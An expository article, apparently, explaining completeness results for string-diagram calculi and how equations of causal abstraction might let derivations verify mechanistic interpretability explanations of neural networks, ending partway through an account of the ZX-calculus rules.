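# Completeness results for diagrammatic calculi and what they could offer interpretability

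## String diagrams, rewrite rules and what a completeness theorem says

A string diagram is a drawing of a process made up of smaller processes. Boxes stand for the smaller processes, and wires for whatever passes between them. Logic circuits and quantum circuits are familiar examples. A diagrammatic calculus adds a list of rewrite rules for replacing one piece of a diagram with another. The calculus is complete when every true equation between diagrams follows from its rules. Completeness theorems exist for Boolean circuits, quantum circuits and simple probabilistic programs. More recently, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) proved one for a broad class of neural networks in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*.

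Waseem (2024) recounts in *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* that the physicist Roger Penrose used string diagrams to track tensor indices, and that Günter Hotz arrived at them separately while modelling digital circuits. In the 1990s André Joyal and Ross Street connected the notation to category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose.

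### Boxes and wires

Diagrams run from left to right. A box f has some number of input wires on its left and output wires on its right, and it can be combined with another box in two ways. In sequence, written f ; g, the outputs of f become the inputs of g, so they must match in number and type. In parallel, written f ⊗ g, the two boxes sit one above the other with no wire between them. A bare wire is also a process, written id, that does nothing, and a crossing is a process that swaps two wires. Every larger diagram is built by repeating sequential and parallel composition.

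Written as text, one process can have many names. Take four boxes in two rows, f then g on top and h then k below. One can build the rows first and stack them, or build the columns first and join them:

(f ; g) ⊗ (h ; k) = (f ⊗ h) ; (g ⊗ k)

This is the interchange law, and on paper its two sides are the same picture. If bare wires replace two of the four boxes, the law becomes the freedom to slide boxes along wires:

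```
──[ f ]─────────         ─────────[ f ]──
                    =
─────────[ g ]──         ──[ g ]─────────
```

In symbols, (f ⊗ id) ; (id ⊗ g) = f ⊗ g = (id ⊗ g) ; (f ⊗ id). The box f acts only on the upper wire and g only on the lower one, so neither depends on the other's output and they can be applied in either order. Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023), in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, give the usual slogan, "only the connectivity matters".

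A theorem justifies sliding boxes. Selinger's *A survey of graphical languages for monoidal categories* (2009) states that an equation follows from the algebraic laws of ; and ⊗ if and only if the drawing of one side deforms into the drawing of the other in the plane. A similar theorem covers diagrams whose wires may cross. The attachment points on a box have an order, so swapping the two inputs of a subtraction box produces a different diagram. Every influence of one box on another must also run along a wire, so the theorem does not cover two subroutines that write to the same memory unless the memory has its own wire.

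### From drawings to a calculus

The basic boxes of a calculus are its generators. *Completeness for Probabilistic Boolean Tapes* (Bonchi and Cioffo, 2026) uses five for Boolean circuits: an AND gate, a NOT gate, the constant 1, a box that copies a bit onto two wires, and a box that discards a bit. OR doesn't need a separate generator because x ∨ y = ¬(¬x ∧ ¬y).

An interpretation assigns a mathematical object to every diagram. For Boolean circuits, a diagram with n input wires and m output wires is assigned a function from n bits to m bits. We only need to choose a function for each generator, because the meaning of a composite diagram is determined by the meanings of its parts. ⟦C ; D⟧ applies ⟦C⟧ and then ⟦D⟧, while ⟦C ⊗ D⟧ applies them side by side to separate inputs.

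A rewrite rule is an equation l = r between two diagrams with the same inputs and outputs. To apply it, find l inside a larger diagram, cut it out and put r in its place. The rule works from right to left as well. A derivation is a finite sequence of such steps. Write Γ for the list of rules, and Γ ⊢ C = D for the statement that some derivation leads from C to D. The two central definitions, as Clément, Delorme and Perdrix (2023) state them in *Minimal Equational Theories for Quantum Circuits*, are then a pair of converse implications:

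- Γ is sound if, for all diagrams C and D, Γ ⊢ C = D implies ⟦C⟧ = ⟦D⟧.
- Γ is complete if, for all diagrams C and D, ⟦C⟧ = ⟦D⟧ implies Γ ⊢ C = D.

Universality is a property of the generators. A calculus is universal if for every object f in the intended range there is a diagram C with ⟦C⟧ = f. A calculus can be complete without being universal. For example, circuits of AND gates alone have a complete set of rules, although no such circuit computes NOT.

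Soundness is usually easier to prove than completeness. It is enough to check each rule once, because the meaning of a diagram depends only on the meanings of its parts, so replacing a part with another of the same meaning doesn't change the meaning of the whole. But a rule is sound only relative to an interpretation. *Generalised Compositional Theories and Diagrammatic Reasoning* (Coecke, Duncan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this by keeping the drawings of Boolean circuits but reinterpreting OR as exclusive-or and NOT as the identity. Each circuit with one output then denotes a polynomial over the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. The rule that distributes AND over OR is still sound, but De Morgan's law, ¬(x ∧ y) = ¬x ∨ ¬y, becomes xy = x + y, which is false at x = 1, y = 0.

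### The Boolean case

Claude Shannon's analysis of switching circuits is the model for what follows, and Zhang and Bölcskei present it as the precursor of their own theorem. A relay circuit has contacts that are closed when a variable xᵢ is 1, and others, written ¬xᵢ, that are open when xᵢ is 1. Contacts in series conduct only if all of them are closed, which is AND. Parallel branches conduct if any one of them does, which is OR. So every series-parallel circuit can be translated into a Boolean formula, and vice versa.

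Their example has five contacts. A contact x₃ stands in series with two parallel branches, one with x₂ then ¬x₁ and the other with ¬x₁ then x₂:

```
  x₃ ∧ ((x₂ ∧ ¬x₁) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂))
= x₃ ∧ ((x₂ ∧ ¬x₁) ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₁))     by a ∧ b = b ∧ a
= x₃ ∧ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₁)                    by a ∨ a = a
```

The first step reorders the second branch, and the second step removes that branch because it now duplicates the first branch. Three contacts remain, and the smaller circuit conducts on exactly the same inputs as the larger one. Both steps would still be valid if x₁ stood for a subcircuit with a thousand inputs, whose truth table would be too large to write out.

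Every such equivalence between Boolean formulas has a derivation. The proof uses a normal form, a standard shape that depends only on the function. For a function of n variables, each row of the truth table with value 1 gives a conjunction that is true on that row alone, containing xᵢ if xᵢ is 1 in that row and ¬xᵢ if it is 0. The disjunction of these terms, in a fixed order, is the canonical disjunctive normal form, which has at most 2ⁿ terms.

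The axioms of Boolean algebra suffice to bring any formula into this shape. De Morgan's laws push negations inwards until they sit on single variables, and distributivity turns the result into a disjunction of conjunctions. A term that contains both x and ¬x is 0 and drops out. A term that lacks some variable x splits in two, by a = a ∧ (x ∨ ¬x) = (a ∧ x) ∨ (a ∧ ¬x). Finally one deletes duplicates and sorts. Take x₁ ∨ x₂ and x₁ ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂), which have the same truth table. In both, x₁ splits into (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂). In the first, x₂ splits into (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂), one term of which is a duplicate. Both formulas arrive at

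(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂).

Let C and D be any two formulas with the same truth table. Each has a derivation to its normal form, and the two normal forms are identical. Running the first derivation forwards and then the second backwards gives a derivation from C to D. This proves completeness, and most completeness proofs in this field follow the same plan. They differ in how hard it is to find a normal form and to show that the rules can reach it.

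A formula can repeat a variable such as x₁, but a wire has only two ends, so a diagram needs a copying box wherever a value is used twice. The term f(g(x), g(x), y), an example from Piedeleu and Zanasi, corresponds to two different diagrams. One copies x and runs g twice, and the other runs g once and copies its output. For Boolean gates the two have the same meaning, but proving this takes a rule, since sliding the boxes and wires around can't turn one diagram into the other. *A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (Piedeleu, Torres-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds rules about copying and discarding to the usual Boolean axioms. With these additions the completeness theorem also holds for circuits, so two Boolean circuits denote the same function if and only if one can be derived from the other using the rules. Explicit copying is especially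 useful once chance enters. As Bonchi and Cioffo point out, x ∧ x = x fails if each x is a separate coin toss. The law still holds as a diagram, because the copying box shows that both inputs of the AND gate come from a single toss.

### What completeness does not promise

Completeness guarantees only that a derivation exists. It is easily confused with several other properties, which anyone judging a completeness claim should treat separately.

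Completeness does not by itself make equality between diagrams decidable. A question is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it, yes or no, in finite time. If a machine can recognise the rules in a complete set, a program can generate all derivations from a diagram C, shortest first, and will eventually reach D if C equals D. If C does not equal D, the search may run forever. A program that can compute normal forms can answer in both cases by comparing those of C and D, but completeness does not guarantee a computable normal form. Decidability does not require complete rules either. In 2015 Coecke and colleagues wrote that no known collection of rules was complete for their language of quantum circuits, though anyone could compare two small circuits by multiplying out their matrices.

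Termination is a property of a procedure for applying rules. A complete set of rules may well contain a ∧ b = b ∧ a, and a procedure that applies this rule whenever it can will swap the same two inputs forever. Equality under the rules can be tested mechanically if each rule can be given a direction so that rewriting always stops and the choice between applicable rules never affects the final result. The second condition is called confluence. The test is to rewrite both diagrams until no rule applies, then compare them. Confluence is laborious to prove, and Coecke and colleagues note that even a simple system can produce so many cases that the proof needs a computer.

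The normal-form proof can also produce extremely long derivations. The exclusive-or of 30 inputs needs only 29 exclusive-or gates, but it has the value 1 on half of all input combinations, so its disjunctive normal form has 2²⁹ terms, more than 500 million. A shorter derivation between two such circuits may exist, as it did for the relays, but the theorem doesn't show how to find it. For some calculi, there are proven lower bounds on the length of derivations.

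A complete set of rules need not be finite. Clément and colleagues proved that for quantum circuits made only of reversible gates, with no quantum bits added or discarded, any complete set must include rules on arbitrarily many wires. Their own set has a handful of small rules and an infinite family, with one rule for each number of control wires. Each rule in the family equates a controlled rotation through a full turn with doing nothing. This looks trivial but does not follow from the other rules. If circuits may add or discard quantum bits, rules on at most three wires are enough. For another set of gates, *A Complete Equational Theory for Real-Clifford+CH Quantum Circuits* (2026) also gives a few equations on up to three wires plus one for every number of wires, and leaves open whether finitely many would be enough.

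Infinite families of rules are not a problem as long as a machine can check whether a given step is an instance of one. Without such a restriction, a completeness claim can be empty. The set of all true equations, for example, is a complete set of rules for any calculus, and every derivation takes one step, but it is useless because checking that step means deciding whether the original equation is true. A completeness theorem is more useful when its rules are few, or at least simple enough to check without evaluating the whole diagram.

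### Checking and finding

When the rules are simple in this sense, checking a derivation is routine and requires no judgement. Each step specifies a rule and a place in the diagram. The checker confirms that the left side of the rule occurs there, substitutes the right side, and compares the result with the next diagram in the sequence. The work grows with the number of steps and the size of the diagrams. A wrong step fails the check whether a person, a search program or a language model produced the derivation.

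Finding the derivation is a separate problem. Many rules may apply at many places, and the right first step may make the diagram bigger, as it did above when x₁ split into two terms for no reason visible in x₁ itself. A search that only simplifies diagrams will miss such derivations, but allowing diagrams to grow makes the search space infinite.

This gap between checking and finding makes derivations attractive as evidence in fields where claims are hard to verify. In one such field, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by taking its internal computation apart. Training, rather than a programmer, has set the network's weights, often billions of them, and nobody can simply read an algorithm off them, so researchers propose one. They may claim, for instance, that one group of units records whether a bracket is still open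 and that a later group uses this record to choose the next symbol. Such a claim is a simpler causal model that is supposed to describe how the network computes its output as well as what the output is, and it predicts what the network would do if someone changed the record. Researchers commonly test the claim by making such changes on a sample of inputs and observing the output, which leaves all the other inputs untested.

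Two rewriting steps showed that the relay circuits were equivalent for every input, so there was no need to test a sample. A derivation might settle a claim about the inside of a neural network in the same way, but the claim would first have to be written as an equation between diagrams that holds exactly when the explanation and the network agree under every intervention the explanation covers. Rules that are complete for the network's input-output function would not be enough by themselves, because two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

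## Writing a causal explanation of a network as an equation

The theory of causal abstraction provides such an equation, which relates two causal models of the same system. A causal model consists of variables and, for every variable that is not an input, a mechanism that computes it from its direct causes. The low-level model is the network as it runs, with a variable for each unit and the trained weights inside the mechanisms. The high-level model is the proposed explanation, with only a few variables, each with a meaning that a person can state. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, point out that researchers know a neural network perfectly, unlike the weather or the brain, for which the low-level model only approximates a truth that nobody can inspect. Whether an explanation fits a given network is therefore a mathematical question.

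An alignment assigns to each high-level variable a set of low-level variables, and no two of these sets overlap. The abstraction map τ turns the values of each set into a value of the corresponding high-level variable. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the model run as before. The alignment matches interventions too: setting Z in the explanation corresponds to setting the units that belong to Z in the network. The explanation is correct if the consistency equation holds for every matched pair of interventions:

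```
──[ network ]──[ τ ]──     =     ──[ τ ]──[ explanation ]──
```

On the left side of the equation, the network runs and then τ translates the result. On the right, τ translates the inputs and then the explanation runs. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) describes the sides as two routes, intervening and then abstracting or abstracting and then intervening, and defines the abstraction error as the mismatch between them. Some definitions omit the equation. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), for example, any map that reaches every high-level value counts as an abstraction, and the error is measured separately afterwards. The exact equation is the natural starting point for derivations, since ordinary rewrite rules prove equality but don't measure how close two unequal sides are.

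### A network small enough to check

Take a network with three inputs a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The function ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has a hidden unit h and an output y:

h = ReLU(a + b − 1)
y = ReLU(h + c) − ReLU(h + c − 1)

The proposed explanation is "Z = a AND b, then Y = Z OR c". The alignment pairs Z with h, Y with y, and each input with itself. Every τ is the identity, with 1 meaning true and 0 meaning false.

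When nobody intervenes, a + b − 1 is −1, 0 or 1, and it is 1 only if a and b are both 1. So h equals a AND b. An intervention on h cuts it off from a and b, after which the output depends only on the chosen value and on c:

| h set to | c | Network output | Z OR c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) − ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1 | 1 |
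| 1 | 1 | ReLU(2) − ReLU(1) = 1 | 1 |

These four rows cover all sixteen combinations of an input and a setting of h. They also cover the eight ordinary runs, because h is always 0 or 1 there. Interventions on Y are trivial, since both models return whatever value Y is set to, so the explanation passes.

The table covers only the values h takes in ordinary runs, but a researcher can set the unit to other values. With h = ½ and c = 0, the output is ½, which is neither true nor false. Rounding h and y to 0 below ½ and to 1 from ½ upwards removes the problem for every h ≥ 0, because for those values the output is the smaller of h + c and 1. With h = −1 and c = 1, however, the output is 0 and the explanation gives 1. A ReLU never outputs −1, so it is debatable whether this case should count against the explanation. Anyone who claims that the equation holds therefore has to state which values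 it covers.

A rival explanation is "P = a OR c, Q = b OR c, then Y = P AND Q". By the distributive law, (a OR c) AND (b OR c) is the same function as (a AND b) OR c, so the rival predicts the right output on all eight inputs. It is still false as an account of this network. If it were true, some τ would recover P from the network's internal values. But P is 0 on the input (a, b, c) = (0, 0, 0) and 1 on (1, 0, 0), while h is 0 on both, so P is not a function of h. P can't be recovered from the two ReLU terms in the output layer either, because they are also 0 on both inputs, and the inputs themselves are already assigned to a, b and c in the alignment. Whether an explanation holds can depend on how freely one may choose τ, but no choice works here.

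The Boolean rules turn one explanation into the other in a single step, so the difference shows only in an equation that mentions h.

### An intervention drawn as an extra input

Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull, of the quantum computing company Quantinuum, bring h into the equation by changing the diagram. They start by strictly separating syntax from semantics. The syntax of a model is a set of labelled wires and boxes, with one wire type for each variable, one box for each mechanism, and no numbers. The semantics consists of sets, functions and probability tables. A model is a structure-preserving map (a functor) from the syntax to the semantics. For a causal model whose variables take finitely many values, each box becomes a table of probabilities for a variable given its direct causes. If every entry is 0 or 1, the mechanism is deterministic, as in the toy network.

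A model also comes with queries, the questions people use it to answer. One query is the output for given inputs, and another is the output when someone sets Z. Each has its own diagram, built from the mechanism boxes. The usual notation for an intervention, Do(Z = 1), combines two steps that Lorenz and Tull separate. The first step deletes the box that computes Z, which leaves its output wire with a loose end and makes Z an input of the diagram alongside a, b and c. The result is what they call an abstract Do-query, written Do(Z). The second step makes the query concrete by plugging a value into the loose end.

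```
ordinary run                     after Do(Z)

a ──┐                            a ──●
    ├──[ AND ]──┐                b ──●
b ──┘           ├──[ OR ]── Y    Z ──┐
                │                    ├──[ OR ]── Y
c ──────────────┘                c ──┘
```

A dot marks a discarded input. The inputs a and b still appear on the right, but they no longer affect Y. A model with free inputs like these is an "open" causal model. Lorenz and Tull (2023) introduced this notion in *Causal models in string diagrams*, as part of a general treatment of causal reasoning with diagrams.

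For the toy network, the consistency equation under interventions on Z becomes

(network with h open) ; τ = τ ; (explanation with Z open)

where both sides now have an input wire for h. This is one equation between two diagrams, and it covers every value that the wire can carry. In the toy case that saves little, because there are only two values. But a unit that stores a 32-bit number has more than four billion possible settings, and a derivation with the wire left open would deal with all of them at once.

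Researchers who experiment on real networks often use interchange interventions. They run the network on a second input, record a unit's value, and insert that value into the first run, rather than setting the unit to an arbitrary value. In the toy network, the input (1, 1, 0) produces h = 1, and inserting that 1 into a run on (0, 0, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1, as the explanation predicts. The diagram of an interchange query contains an extra copy of the model for each inserted value, with the relevant wire of the copy connected to the open wire of the main run. All the free inputs of the diagram are then ordinary inputs of the network. Lorenz and Tull show that consistency under interchange interventions is exactly consistency under Do-interventions restricted to values that can arise in this way. This requirement is weaker than consistency under all Do-interventions, and it excludes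 the awkward case h = −1.

### Pulling τ through the diagram

In category theory, an abstraction in this sense is a natural transformation. This is a family of translation maps τ, one for each type of wire, such that translating before a process gives the same result as translating after it. In a diagram, one can therefore move τ from the output side of a box to the input side, changing the box from low-level to high-level.

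The toy network shows how this works. Write f for the box that computes h from a and b, and g for the box that computes y from h and c. The table and the calculation of h established two local equations:

f ; τ = (τ ⊗ τ) ; AND
g ; τ = (τ ⊗ τ) ; OR

The equation for the whole network follows from these by rewriting:

```
  (f ⊗ id) ; g ; τ
= (f ⊗ id) ; (τ ⊗ τ) ; OR              by the equation for g
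= (τ ⊗ τ ⊗ τ) ; (AND ⊗ id) ; OR        by sliding and the equation for f
```

When h is open, f drops out of the diagram and the equation for g is enough. These steps don't depend on what f and g do internally, so they would work for boxes of any size that satisfy the two local equations.

Lorenz and Tull carry out a larger derivation of the same type for an example from Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. In the low-level model, 99 people vote on a petition after seeing one or both of two advertisements, and a final variable T counts the votes in favour. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the petition passes, which requires more than 49 votes. The map τ adds up the votes within each group and turns the total T into pass or fail. An intervention on the first group in the low-level model fixes 33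 individual votes, the other 66 people respond to the advertisements, and the total is compared with 49. To make the same intervention in the high-level model, one first adds up the 33 fixed votes and enters the sum as the group's value. Lorenz and Tull prove that the two procedures agree by moving three τ boxes through copying boxes, which is valid because τ is deterministic, and then applying the local equations for the groups and the result.

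### Downward, upward and component-level abstraction

A downward abstraction assigns one low-level query to each high-level query. In the voting example, it maps Do(G₁), which opens the wire for the first group's count, to the query that opens the wires of the group's 33 members. An upward abstraction maps low-level queries to high-level ones. It suits concrete interventions, where many low-level settings have the same high-level meaning. For example, there are 33 ways to fix the first group's votes so that exactly one is a yes, and all of them correspond to G₁ = 1. The upward map is partial because some low-level interventions have no high-level counterpart. Fixing one person's vote, for example, doesn't fix the group's count.

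According to Lorenz and Tull, earlier work on causal abstraction used only upward abstractions. They consider the downward form more basic, and prove that plugging values into the open wires of a downward abstraction yields an upward one if τ reaches every high-level value. Most of the established definitions fit this pattern. The central one is constructive abstraction, which requires an alignment with non-overlapping sets and consistency under every Do-query of the explanation. Another version lets several copies of a model share their random inputs in order to cover counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened in the same circumstances under a different intervention.

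The downward form is more convenient for building derivations because its equations contain no particular values. But constructive abstraction requires one equation for each subset of the explanation's non-input variables, because an intervention can target any combination of them. An explanation with 20 such variables needs 2²⁰ equations, slightly more than a million.

Component-level abstraction reduces this number. It assigns a piece of the low-level diagram to each mechanism of the explanation and requires one local equation per mechanism, like the equations for f and g above. The explanation with 20 variables then needs 20 equations instead of a million. In the strictest form, τ does nothing, and each high-level box is shorthand for a low-level diagram with the same meaning. When a constructive abstraction extends to the components in this way, Lorenz and Tull call it a mechanism-level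 causal abstraction, which they believe is a new notion.

They also prove when such an extension exists, which depends only on the wiring. For deterministic models such as neural networks, every path from the units of one variable in the explanation to the units of another must pass through a direct cause that the explanation lists for the second variable. The toy network satisfies this condition. The unit h feeds the output, but Z is one of the listed causes of Y. A constructive abstraction can hold even where the condition fails, if influence along the path that avoids the listed causes never changes the second variable's translated value. The local equations are then unavailable, and one has to prove the equations for whole queries.

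The condition is stricter for models with randomness. Suppose that in the low-level model a variable W determines Z, and Z determines both X and Y, while the explanation leaves out Z and computes X and Y separately from W. Replacing each mechanism in the explanation with its low-level diagram produces two boxes for Z, where the original has one box and copies its output. For deterministic boxes, these diagrams are equal by the same copying rule that Boolean circuits needed for f(g(x), g(x), y). That rule doesn't hold for random boxes, because two separate coin tosses can give different results, unlike two copies of one toss. So whether an explanation holds at the level of mechanisms can depend on which diagram rules one allows.

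Lorenz and Tull conclude, to their own surprise, that for models with random mechanisms, this form of abstraction can be defined without mentioning interventions. If the mechanisms agree locally and the overall wiring diagram meets a certain condition, the models agree under every intervention. Lorenz and Tull leave open how many of the abstractions that matter in practice are of this kind.

Large networks often store several concepts in the same units, each as a different pattern of activity. The framework handles this by applying an invertible change of variables to the network, then looking for an ordinary constructive abstraction of the result. Setting one of the new variables usually changes many of the original units together, by amounts that can depend on their current state. Such an intervention is precisely defined, but it is not a plain Do-intervention on the original network.

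### An earlier categorical definition and its repair

A few months earlier, Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, had independently defined causal abstraction as a natural transformation. Their definition uses a structure-preserving map ι from high-level diagrams to low-level ones and deterministic translation maps τ that satisfy a local equation for each mechanism. To represent interventions, they consider only diagrams in which every mechanism box appears at most once. They state that for any sets of variables A and B there is exactly one such diagram from A to B, and that it represents the effect on B of setting A. Their main theorem is that two models satisfy the definition exactly when their interventional distributions agree after translation.

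Lorenz and Tull give a counterexample to the uniqueness claim with two variables, where X causes Y. One diagram from X to Y feeds the given value of X into the mechanism for Y. Another discards that value, generates a new one from X's own mechanism, and feeds that in instead. Both diagrams use each box at most once, but the first gives the distribution of Y under an intervention that sets X, and the second gives its distribution without an intervention.

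The definition becomes sound if it admits only diagrams wired together in the standard way from the causal graph, with no extra paths whose outputs are discarded. These diagrams correspond one-to-one with the abstract Do-queries. The repaired definition is narrower than Englberger and Dhami intended. It describes mechanism-level abstractions, apart from a minor difference over whether τ must reach every value, and so misses some constructive ones. For example, it misses an explanation that omits a variable Z with a fixed value that feeds both X and Y. The explanation and the low-level model agree under all interventions on X and Y, but translating the explanation into low-level diagrams duplicates the box for Z.

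The gap concerns common causes, which also play a special role in Englberger and Dhami's account of which graphs can serve as abstractions of a given causal graph. They allow merging two nodes into one that keeps all their incoming and outgoing arrows, or deleting a node and connecting its parents directly to its children. A common cause, meaning a node that feeds two different nodes, cannot be deleted. They also show that conclusions reached on the smaller graph with the do-calculus, Judea Pearl's three rules for reasoning about interventions, remain valid for the larger one. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a neural network's activity as a combination of a few out of many learned features, and they interpret training one as a search for a suitable τ. The search starts from a network that packs more concepts than it has dimensions into the same units, and ends with a model in which each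 concept has its own wire.

### Short explanations and faithful ones

All of this presupposes that somebody has an explanation to test. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a workshop paper, deal with the step before, which is to find a decomposition of the network that is worth explaining. They too describe a network as a diagram with an interpretation ⟦·⟧, and add a third domain, the terms in which people explain things. A component f can then receive an explanation in two ways. One map, I_S, explains it by its place in the diagram. The other, I_C, explains it by the function it computes. Their basic condition is that the two agree:

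I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧)

Two components that compute the same function must therefore receive the same explanation, wherever they sit in the network, so a label such as "bracket counter" can't depend only on a unit's position.

A useless explanation can easily satisfy this condition. If one labels every component "a mathematical function", the two maps will agree. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add compositional faithfulness, which requires that one can reconstruct each component's function from its explanation, exactly or within a tolerance. In the toy network, one can rebuild the first box's truth table from the label "AND", but not from "a mathematical function". Because the requirement applies to every component, wiring the reconstructed components together also recovers the behaviour of the whole network.

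Among faithful explanations they prefer the shortest. The measure is a description length in bits with three parts:

L = L(wiring) + Σ L(⟦f⟧) + L(I_C)

The first two terms measure the length of the descriptions of the diagram and of each component's function. The third measures the length of the description relating those functions to concepts that people have, which depends on the reader. They prove that the total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation. To reduce the total, they use refinement, which replaces components with diagrams of simpler parts without changing the behaviour. A refinement is compressive if it doesn't increase the first two terms. By their parsimony criterion, a compressive refinement doesn't increase the total if and only if it reduces those two terms by at least as much as any increase in the third. They conjecture that compressing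 a network tends to make it more understandable, but their theorems do not rely on this.

How much a refinement reveals about a network's mechanism depends on how much of the network's structure the starting diagram contains. Suppose one starts with the whole toy network as a single box that computes y from a, b and c. Then (a AND b) OR c and (a OR c) AND (b OR c) are both legitimate refinements, since both leave the behaviour unchanged. The first has two gates and the second has three plus a copying box, so a code that adds length for each part gives the first a shorter description. The first is also the correct explanation of this network. But one could easily build another network with units that compute a OR c and b OR c, and the same code would still give the first explanation a shorter description, even though it would be wrong. If one starts instead from a diagram that already shows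 h as a wire, the second explanation is no longer a refinement, because some part of the refined diagram has to compute h from a and b.

Gauderis and colleagues note that current methods range from keeping the network's own units to ignoring its original structure entirely. They consider their approach compatible with causal abstraction. Their refinement corresponds to the strict form of component-level abstraction, and measuring the reconstruction error on interventions as well as on ordinary data makes faithfulness causal.

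### Equations without a complete set of rules

These papers define a correct explanation and give equations it has to satisfy, but none lists rewrite rules and proves that every true equation of this form follows from them. Lorenz and Tull mention in a footnote that a model's syntax may include equations between diagrams, so that two diagrams count as the same if the equations rewrite one into the other, but they do not pursue the possibility. Gauderis and colleagues have a similar footnote. The do-calculus in Englberger and Dhami is a set of rules, but it applies to causal graphs and probabilities and does not cover weights or ReLUs. A limited search for later work also found no complete rule set for abstraction equations, which is some evidence, but not proof, that none has appeared.

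The derivation for the toy network shows where rules are missing. Pulling τ through the diagram took only general steps, which hold for all boxes with the right local equations. The local equations came from checking cases. Checking that ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a AND b took four cases, but a unit with 100 binary inputs has 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Proving such equations by rewriting requires rules that relate addition, constants and ReLU to the operations of the explanation.

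Such rules would also need a way to specify which values a wire can carry. The equation for h is true when a and b are 0 or 1, but at a = b = ¾ the unit outputs ½, while AND is undefined. To state the equation correctly, a rule system would need a separate type of wire for binary values, or some equivalent device.

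## How the ZX-calculus was proved complete

Bob Coecke and Ross Duncan introduced the ZX-calculus, a diagrammatic calculus for quantum computing, in 2008. Researchers took nine more years to find a set of rules that derives every true equation between its diagrams. During that time, they proved several times that the existing rules were incomplete. The eventual completeness proofs relied on another calculus, which Coecke and Aleks Kissinger had devised to study entanglement. The way researchers closed this gap is a useful precedent for work on neural networks, where they still have to check local equations case by case.

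### Spiders

The state of a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, is a column of two complex numbers. The columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), written |0⟩ and |1⟩, correspond to the bit values 0 and 1. The state of n qubits has 2ⁿ entries, one for each string of n bits, so a diagram with n input wires and m output wires denotes a matrix with 2ⁿ columns and 2ᵐ rows. The matrix |y⟩⟨x| sends |x⟩ to |y⟩ and every state orthogonal to |x⟩ to zero.

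The generators are nodes with any number of wires, or legs, which is why people call them spiders. Each spider has a colour, Z or X, and an angle α, its phase. A Z-spider denotes the matrix

Z(α) = |0…0⟩⟨0…0| + e^(iα) |1…1⟩⟨1…1|

with one digit inside ⟨…| for each input and one inside |…⟩ for each output. The formula for an X-spider is the same, except that |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 replaces |0⟩ and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 replaces |1⟩. With one input and one output, the matrices are

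```
         1      0                      1 + e^(iα)   1 − e^(iα)
Z(α) =                    X(α) =  ½ ·
         0    e^(iα)                   1 − e^(iα)   1 + e^(iα)
```

At α = 0 both spiders are plain wires. At α = π the X-spider is the NOT gate, which swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, while the Z-spider leaves |0⟩ unchanged and multiplies |1⟩ by −1. Most papers draw Z-spiders green and X-spiders red. Van de Wetering (2020), in *ZX-calculus for the working quantum computer scientist*, traces this convention to the two markers that Coecke and Duncan had at their whiteboard in 2007.

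The spiders include two familiar Boolean boxes. The Z-spider with phase 0, one input and two outputs copies bits, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. The X-spider with phase 0, two inputs and one output computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, apart from a constant factor of 1/√2. By the usual convention, two diagrams count as equal if their matrices differ only by a non-zero factor.

It doesn't matter which legs of a spider one draws as inputs, so a ZX-diagram is just a graph. One can move the spiders and bend the wires as long as the connections stay the same. Spiders are enough to build every complex matrix with 2ⁿ columns and 2ᵐ rows, so the calculus is universal.

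### The rules, and two CNOT gates in a row

Several competing rule sets exist, but they share a core. The core also uses a box for the Hadamard gate H, which swaps |0⟩ with |+⟩ and |1⟩ with |−⟩.

| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Fusion | Two spiders of the same colour with a wire between them merge into one, and their phases add. |
| Identity | A spider with phase 0 and two legs is a plain wire. |
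| Colour change | An H on every leg of a spider changes its colour. Two H boxes in a row cancel. |
| Copy | A one-legged spider with phase 0 can pass through a spider of the other colour, which disappears and leaves a copy of the one-legged spider on each remaining leg. |
| π-commutation | A NOT gate on one leg of a Z-spider moves to all the other legs, and the phase changes from α to −α. |
| Bialgebra | Taking the XOR of two wires and copying the result equals copying both wires and taking the XOR twice. |
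| Complementarity | Two wires between a Z-spider and an X-spider cancel. |

Every rule also holds with the colours exchanged, because of colour change. The bialgebra rule is easy to check on bits, since both sides take x and y to two copies of x XOR y. The bialgebra rule and the copy rule require spiders with phase 0.

Complementarity follows from the other rules. Consider a Z-spider and an X-spider with two wires between them, an input on the Z-spider and an output on the X-spider:

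```
──Z══X──    =    ──X──Z──    =    ──Z    X──
                   │  │
                   Z  X
```

To reach the middle diagram, we use the identity rule backwards to insert an X-spider and then a Z-spider into one of the two wires, so that the four spiders form a ring. We then use fusion backwards to give each new spider a third leg that ends in a one-legged spider of its own colour. The ring now has the shape of one side of the bialgebra rule, so we can replace it with a single X-spider and a single Z-spider joined by one wire. Finally, the one-legged Z-spider copies through the X-spider, and the one-legged X-spider copies through the Z-spider. This leaves a diagram between them without inputs or outputs, which denotes the number √2, and we drop it by the convention about constant factors.

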